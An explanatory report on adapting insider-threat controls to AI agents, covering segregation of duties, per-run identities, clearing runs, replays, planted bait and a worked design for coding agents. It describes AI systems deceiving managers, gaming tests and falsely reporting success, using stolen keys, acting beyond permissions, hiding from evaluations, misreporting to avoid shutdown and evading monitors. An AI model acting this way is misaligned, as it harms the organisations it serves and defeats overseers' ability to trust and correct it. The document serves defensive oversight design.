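Outside assessors see a company's agents for a few months at most, so any organisation that uses agents every day needs its own controls. It probably already has some for employees. Each works on people for a particular reason, such as the fear of losing a job or a stand-in's independent judgement. To judge whether a control will work on an agent, the organisation has to ask whether that reason still applies.

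### The case for treating agents as insiders

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider threat as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The definition does not require malice, so officials can apply it to an AI model without first determining what the model intends.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that an AI model with privileged access and the ability to act against its organisation's wishes poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider. They note that the US military now runs AI models on classified networks, and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and could benefit from the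 extra testing they recommend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, also warns that agents inside an organisation could pose insider threats.

Official rules have been slow to address AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues found that most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to personnel. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers people using AI to deceive employees, but not agents as insiders.

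The fullest official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the cyber security agencies of its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its invented examples, a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs too. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, destroying an independent record for the employee's benefit.

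In a less serious real case in August, an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe, according to a news report cited by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

### Where the comparison misleads

The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that controls designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents. A sponsored post on the website of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, gives one reason. Security programmes usually assume that people work fairly predictable hours in known roles and can explain what they did. An agent might repair a web page at 2 a.m. and analyse sales figures five minutes later, so software that looks for unusual activity would have little regular pattern to compare it with.

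People and AI agents differ more in their motives. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, generally favour applying personnel security to AI, but also show where it fails. In an experiment they describe, a model traded on an inside tip, although it had information that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid its reasons from its manager. Kerviel also lied about his trades, but he had a job to lose. Martin and Mercer argue that the model was pursuing its stated goal of making money, and that it would not be obvious to a model that someone who wants to keep their job should do what managers say.

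Screening for motives therefore reveals little about an AI agent. An employer can check a job applicant for debts or a criminal record, but an AI model has neither. The nearest substitute is to test the model before giving it access. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so in real use.

Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, except in teams that people had set up. This difference between AI systems and people has since narrowed. The hundreds of agents that cooperated in July 2026 did so without anyone assigning them to a team.

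Comparing agents to employees can also make agents seem harder to control than they are. An employer can come close to rerunning a past situation to see whether an agent would steal again, and to replacing the agent every evening with one that has the same skills but none of its memories. An employer can't do either with an employee.

### Splitting work between agents

Segregation of duties works on people for two reasons. A trader who can't access the settlement system can't falsify its records, and a colleague who can access it may refuse to help. The first reason applies fully to agents. An agent without the password to a live website can't log in to change the site, whatever model it runs on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend giving agents separate roles, such as reading information or carrying out actions, with clear boundaries between them.

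The second reason is doubtful when both agents are copies of one model. Suppose, with invented figures, that every copy overlooks the same 8% of harmful code changes, and that each copy also overlooks 2% of the rest at random. A single reviewer misses

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02 ≈ 9.8%

and two reviewers both miss

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02² ≈ 8.0%

Ten copies of the same reviewer would still miss 8%, but two reviewers that each miss 8% and make unrelated mistakes would together miss only about 1%.

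The Five Eyes agencies recommend that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. They do not mention using different models in this recommendation. Martin and Mercer suggest that models from different vendors check one another, much as colleagues might notice each other's misconduct, but they report no test of this for detecting insiders. They also note that nearly all mainstream models tend to flatter their users, so models from different vendors can share a fault.

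A checker's independence also depends on what it reads and who controls it. A reviewer from another vendor adds little if it sees only the first agent's summary. It needs the code change and the system logs, and the first agent must have no way to edit the reviewer's instructions or send it messages. Even then, the reviewer may be too trusting, like the model that reviewed the July transcripts.

### Knowing which agent acted

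A personal login is useful because it connects an action to someone an investigator can question. A shared login, like the one OpenAI's agents had, breaks that connection. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys. They also recommend that organisations keep a register of approved agents and periodically compare it with the agents running, which is a form of reconciliation. Any running agent missing from the register should lose access.

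Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar interim advice on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also recommended using short-lived credentials, naming who is responsible for each agent's operations and being able to halt agents immediately. It had yet to publish its formal guidance.

No settled standard exists for what an agent's identity should include. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, asks whether an identity should last for one task or be permanent, and how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

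An agent's identity would probably be most useful to an investigator if it covered a single run, because a label such as "coding agent 7" could refer to a thousand runs on three versions of a model. The log should record the run, the model version, the instructions and the person who started the run. If an agent starts helper agents, the log should also record which agent gave them access.

Even a correct identity may not show who was in control. In another of the Five Eyes examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and gets the agent to approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual job. Agents can also use stolen keys, as they did at Hugging Face, although a key that expires within an hour is much less useful to a thief. The case for separate identities is based on reasoning and incidents like these, not on a trial measuring how much they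 improve detection.

### Ending a run and clearing up after it

Mandatory leave exposes fraud when whoever covers for the employee has to deal with consequences the employee normally hides. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to end its run, clear what it left for later runs, and give the task to a fresh agent. Clearing includes deleting notes and saved memory, cancelling scheduled jobs, revoking unexpired keys and stopping any helper agents still running.

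What an agent leaves behind can have effects after its run ends, although Martin and Mercer thought continued harm after removal was less plausible from an AI system than from a resentful former employee. In May 2026, agents left messages that helped other agents reach the internet.

The fresh agent should start from the original task and the last approved version of the work, without its predecessor's notes. Suppose the predecessor reports that it made a web page load 40% faster, when it only changed the speed test to skip the slowest part. The fresh agent may repeat the claim if it reads the notes, but it will find that the page is no faster if it runs the original test.

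Before clearing anything, the organisation should copy it to storage that agents can't reach, because clearing may destroy evidence of misconduct. Clearing also leaves the model unchanged, and OpenAI's agents soon started a new message board after losing the first. The guidance recommends temporary credentials and the ability to restore an earlier version, which would help with parts of this routine. The whole routine might expose misconduct as a banker's holiday can, but no trial yet supports this.

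### Whether agents will report one another

Tips expose many workplace frauds because the people who notice them often have no part in the scheme and may have reasons to object. Copies of one model differ less from each other than people do, and the July transcripts showed no agent trying to alert a human.

In other circumstances, a model may report too freely. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing, in which a model reports information without telling the organisation using it, among the behaviours researchers have observed in tests. If the information were classified, the report could itself be a leak. An organisation might therefore face both problems, with some agents failing to report an attack and others sending its secrets to outsiders.

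Martin and Mercer include reporting channels among the measures that carry over to AI. An organisation could give each agent a way to message its security team and say in the instructions when to use it. It could then stage 200 runs in which one agent sees another misuse a password, and count the reports. Unless most agents reported the misuse, the organisation should use any reports it receives but rely on other controls.

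Tips from people about agents are more promising. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list had a personal reason to complain, and Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Companies that use agents should therefore give outsiders an address for reports and have someone read them.

### Whether penalties deter an agent

A penalty deters only those with something to lose, and it is unclear what that would be for an AI agent. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as the AI equivalent of a disciplinary measure. Switching off a model stops it from misbehaving again, but it deters misbehaviour only if the prospect changes the model's behaviour beforehand. Martin and Mercer's proposal for deterrence targets outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI system. Threatening an agent with shutdown could even backfire, since the Australian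 Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

Developers can instead penalise misconduct during training, which changes the model's later behaviour. Suppose a model that can't complete a task honestly scores 0. It scores 10 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 if the grader catches it. With a 20% chance of detection, cheating scores on average

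0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

so the training still favours it. The grader would have to catch more than a third of the cheating to reverse this. If the model found a hidden way to cheat that the grader caught only 5% of the time, its average score would rise to 8.5, so the training would favour concealment too.

These figures are invented, but the agents in the July attack likewise put their effort into deceiving the check they expected.

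Penalties still make sense for the people in charge of agents. The Five Eyes agencies ask organisations to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. Managers have more reason to read alerts if they may have to explain why they ignored one.

### Asking the systems the agent used

Confirmation works on people when the checker asks for evidence directly from an outsider who holds it. This is often possible with agents, because they do most of their work through systems that can keep their own logs. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs, holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it, and using several independent monitors to compare agents' reports with system logs.

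*AgentSWE* provides some direct evidence for this comparison, since logs often contradicted the agents' claims. But the study tested false reports in general, so it does not establish how often logs would expose an agent that was trying to hide something.

The checker has to fetch the logs without the agent's help. If the agent retrieves and summarises them, the checker is in the same position as Daiwa's inspectors, who relied on statements that had passed through Iguchi's department. Some actions may also leave no useful log entry. A system that logs when data is changed but not when it is read would have no record of an agent looking at a password, and the Five Eyes agencies warn that some tools act outside the system that monitors the agent.

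### Rereading and replaying runs

An auditor who picks one of an employee's files at random sees only what the employee wrote down. With an agent, the auditor can read the stored record of a whole run, then put the same model in the same situation again. Martin and Mercer point out that models do not tire during testing, and estimate that testers with enough resources might evaluate a model in a day.

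A single replay proves little, because an agent may act differently each time even when the instructions appear identical. If it misbehaves in 2% of replays, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 20 replays is

0.98^20 ≈ 67%

About 150 replays would give a 95% chance of seeing the misconduct at least once. Auditors could then change one thing, such as an ambiguous instruction, and repeat the replays to see whether the misconduct rate falls.

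Replays need a copy of the files and systems the agent was using and the same version of the model, which the investigators of the July attack could not get. A company that rents a model should therefore ask the vendor how long it will keep old versions available.

The trials in Indonesia and Brazil support random audits of agents less strongly than they might seem to, because those audits worked largely by deterring people who feared the consequences. If an agent has no such fear, auditing it is worthwhile only if what the audits find justifies the effort.

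### Planted bait

An employer can leave a dummy password on a shared drive and wait to see who uses it. This is risky with staff, because people may resent the trap and will probably warn their colleagues. A fresh AI agent won't remember the last test unless someone left it a note, so the employer can repeat the test thousands of times. False alarms should also be rare if no legitimate task requires the password.

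The main weakness is that a model may recognise the test. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may behave differently when an evaluation is under way, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes showed signs of suspecting one. Suppose an agent uses the dummy password in 5% of the runs it takes to be real, never uses it when it suspects a test, and suspects 60% of the tests. It will take the bait in only

0.05 × 0.4 = 2%

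of them, so the employer will underestimate the problem by more than half.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents in the specific circumstances where an organisation will use them, and Martin and Mercer would keep the tests secret. Bait placed among real work meets both requirements. It seems likely to be more convincing than an artificial scenario, but this too is an argument rather than a finding. An employer could test it by comparing how often agents take the bait in each setting.

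### A worked design for coding agents

A hypothetical company sells theatre tickets online and runs AI agents 2,000 times a week to fix faults in its website. Following the Five Eyes advice, it keeps the agents away from payments and customer data. A programmer opens each task, a worker agent edits an isolated copy of the code, and a reviewer agent from another vendor examines the change. A separate release service then publishes approved changes.

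| Control | Record it uses | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties | Code changes and test results, taken directly from the server that runs the tests | The reviewer agent can reject a change; a programmer who did not open the task must approve changes to tests, permissions or logging |
| Individual credentials | Access log showing the run, model version and programmer responsible | The platform team's software compares it hourly with the list of approved runs; the team cancels unknown keys |
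| Ending runs | Inventory of files, scheduled jobs and keys left by each run | The platform team stores a copy, clears the rest and sends anything unexplained to the security officer |
| Tips | Messages from agents, staff and outsiders | The security officer on duty checks the logs before closing any report |
| Penalties for staff | Record of alerts and the reasons staff gave for closing them | The head of engineering reviews it monthly and deals with managers who ignored alerts |
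| Confirmation | Logs from the code host and other outside suppliers | The security officer compares them with the agents' final reports and investigates differences |
| Random audit | Twenty complete runs a week, chosen by chance, and replays of suspicious ones | An internal auditor from outside engineering reports to the board's audit committee |
| Planted bait | Log of attempts to use a dummy password | Software suspends the run; the security officer decides whether it may resume |

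The agents can't write to the storage that holds these records. The security officer can stop any run, and the programmer waiting for the result can't restart it.

Suppose a worker agent can't repair the seating plan, so it disables the test that keeps failing and reports that all tests pass. The server's own record shows one fewer test than before. If the reviewer agent overlooks this, the change still needs a programmer's approval because it affects a test. If the worker agent then finds a colleague's key in an old file and uses it to publish the change, the hourly comparison shows that the key was used without an approved run. The faulty page could have been live for an hour by then, so the release service should also refuse any change that lacks a recorded approval.

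The human workload is manageable if the alerts are reasonably accurate. If 5% of the runs need a programmer's approval at ten minutes each, approvals take about 17 hours a week. Twenty audits at 45 minutes each take another 15 hours, and 40 alerts at 15 minutes each take 10. The total of 42 hours is about one full-time job, not counting the replays or the platform team's work.

The design is weakest against a harmful change that looks like ordinary code, because the logs would appear normal and both the reviewer agent and a programmer might accept it. The random audits would cover 1,040 runs in a year. If 0.3% of all runs contained misconduct that the auditor could recognise, the chance of finding none would be

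0.997^1040 ≈ 4%

so a year of clean audits would make a rate above 0.3% unlikely. At 2,000 runs a week, that still leaves room for up to six bad runs every week.
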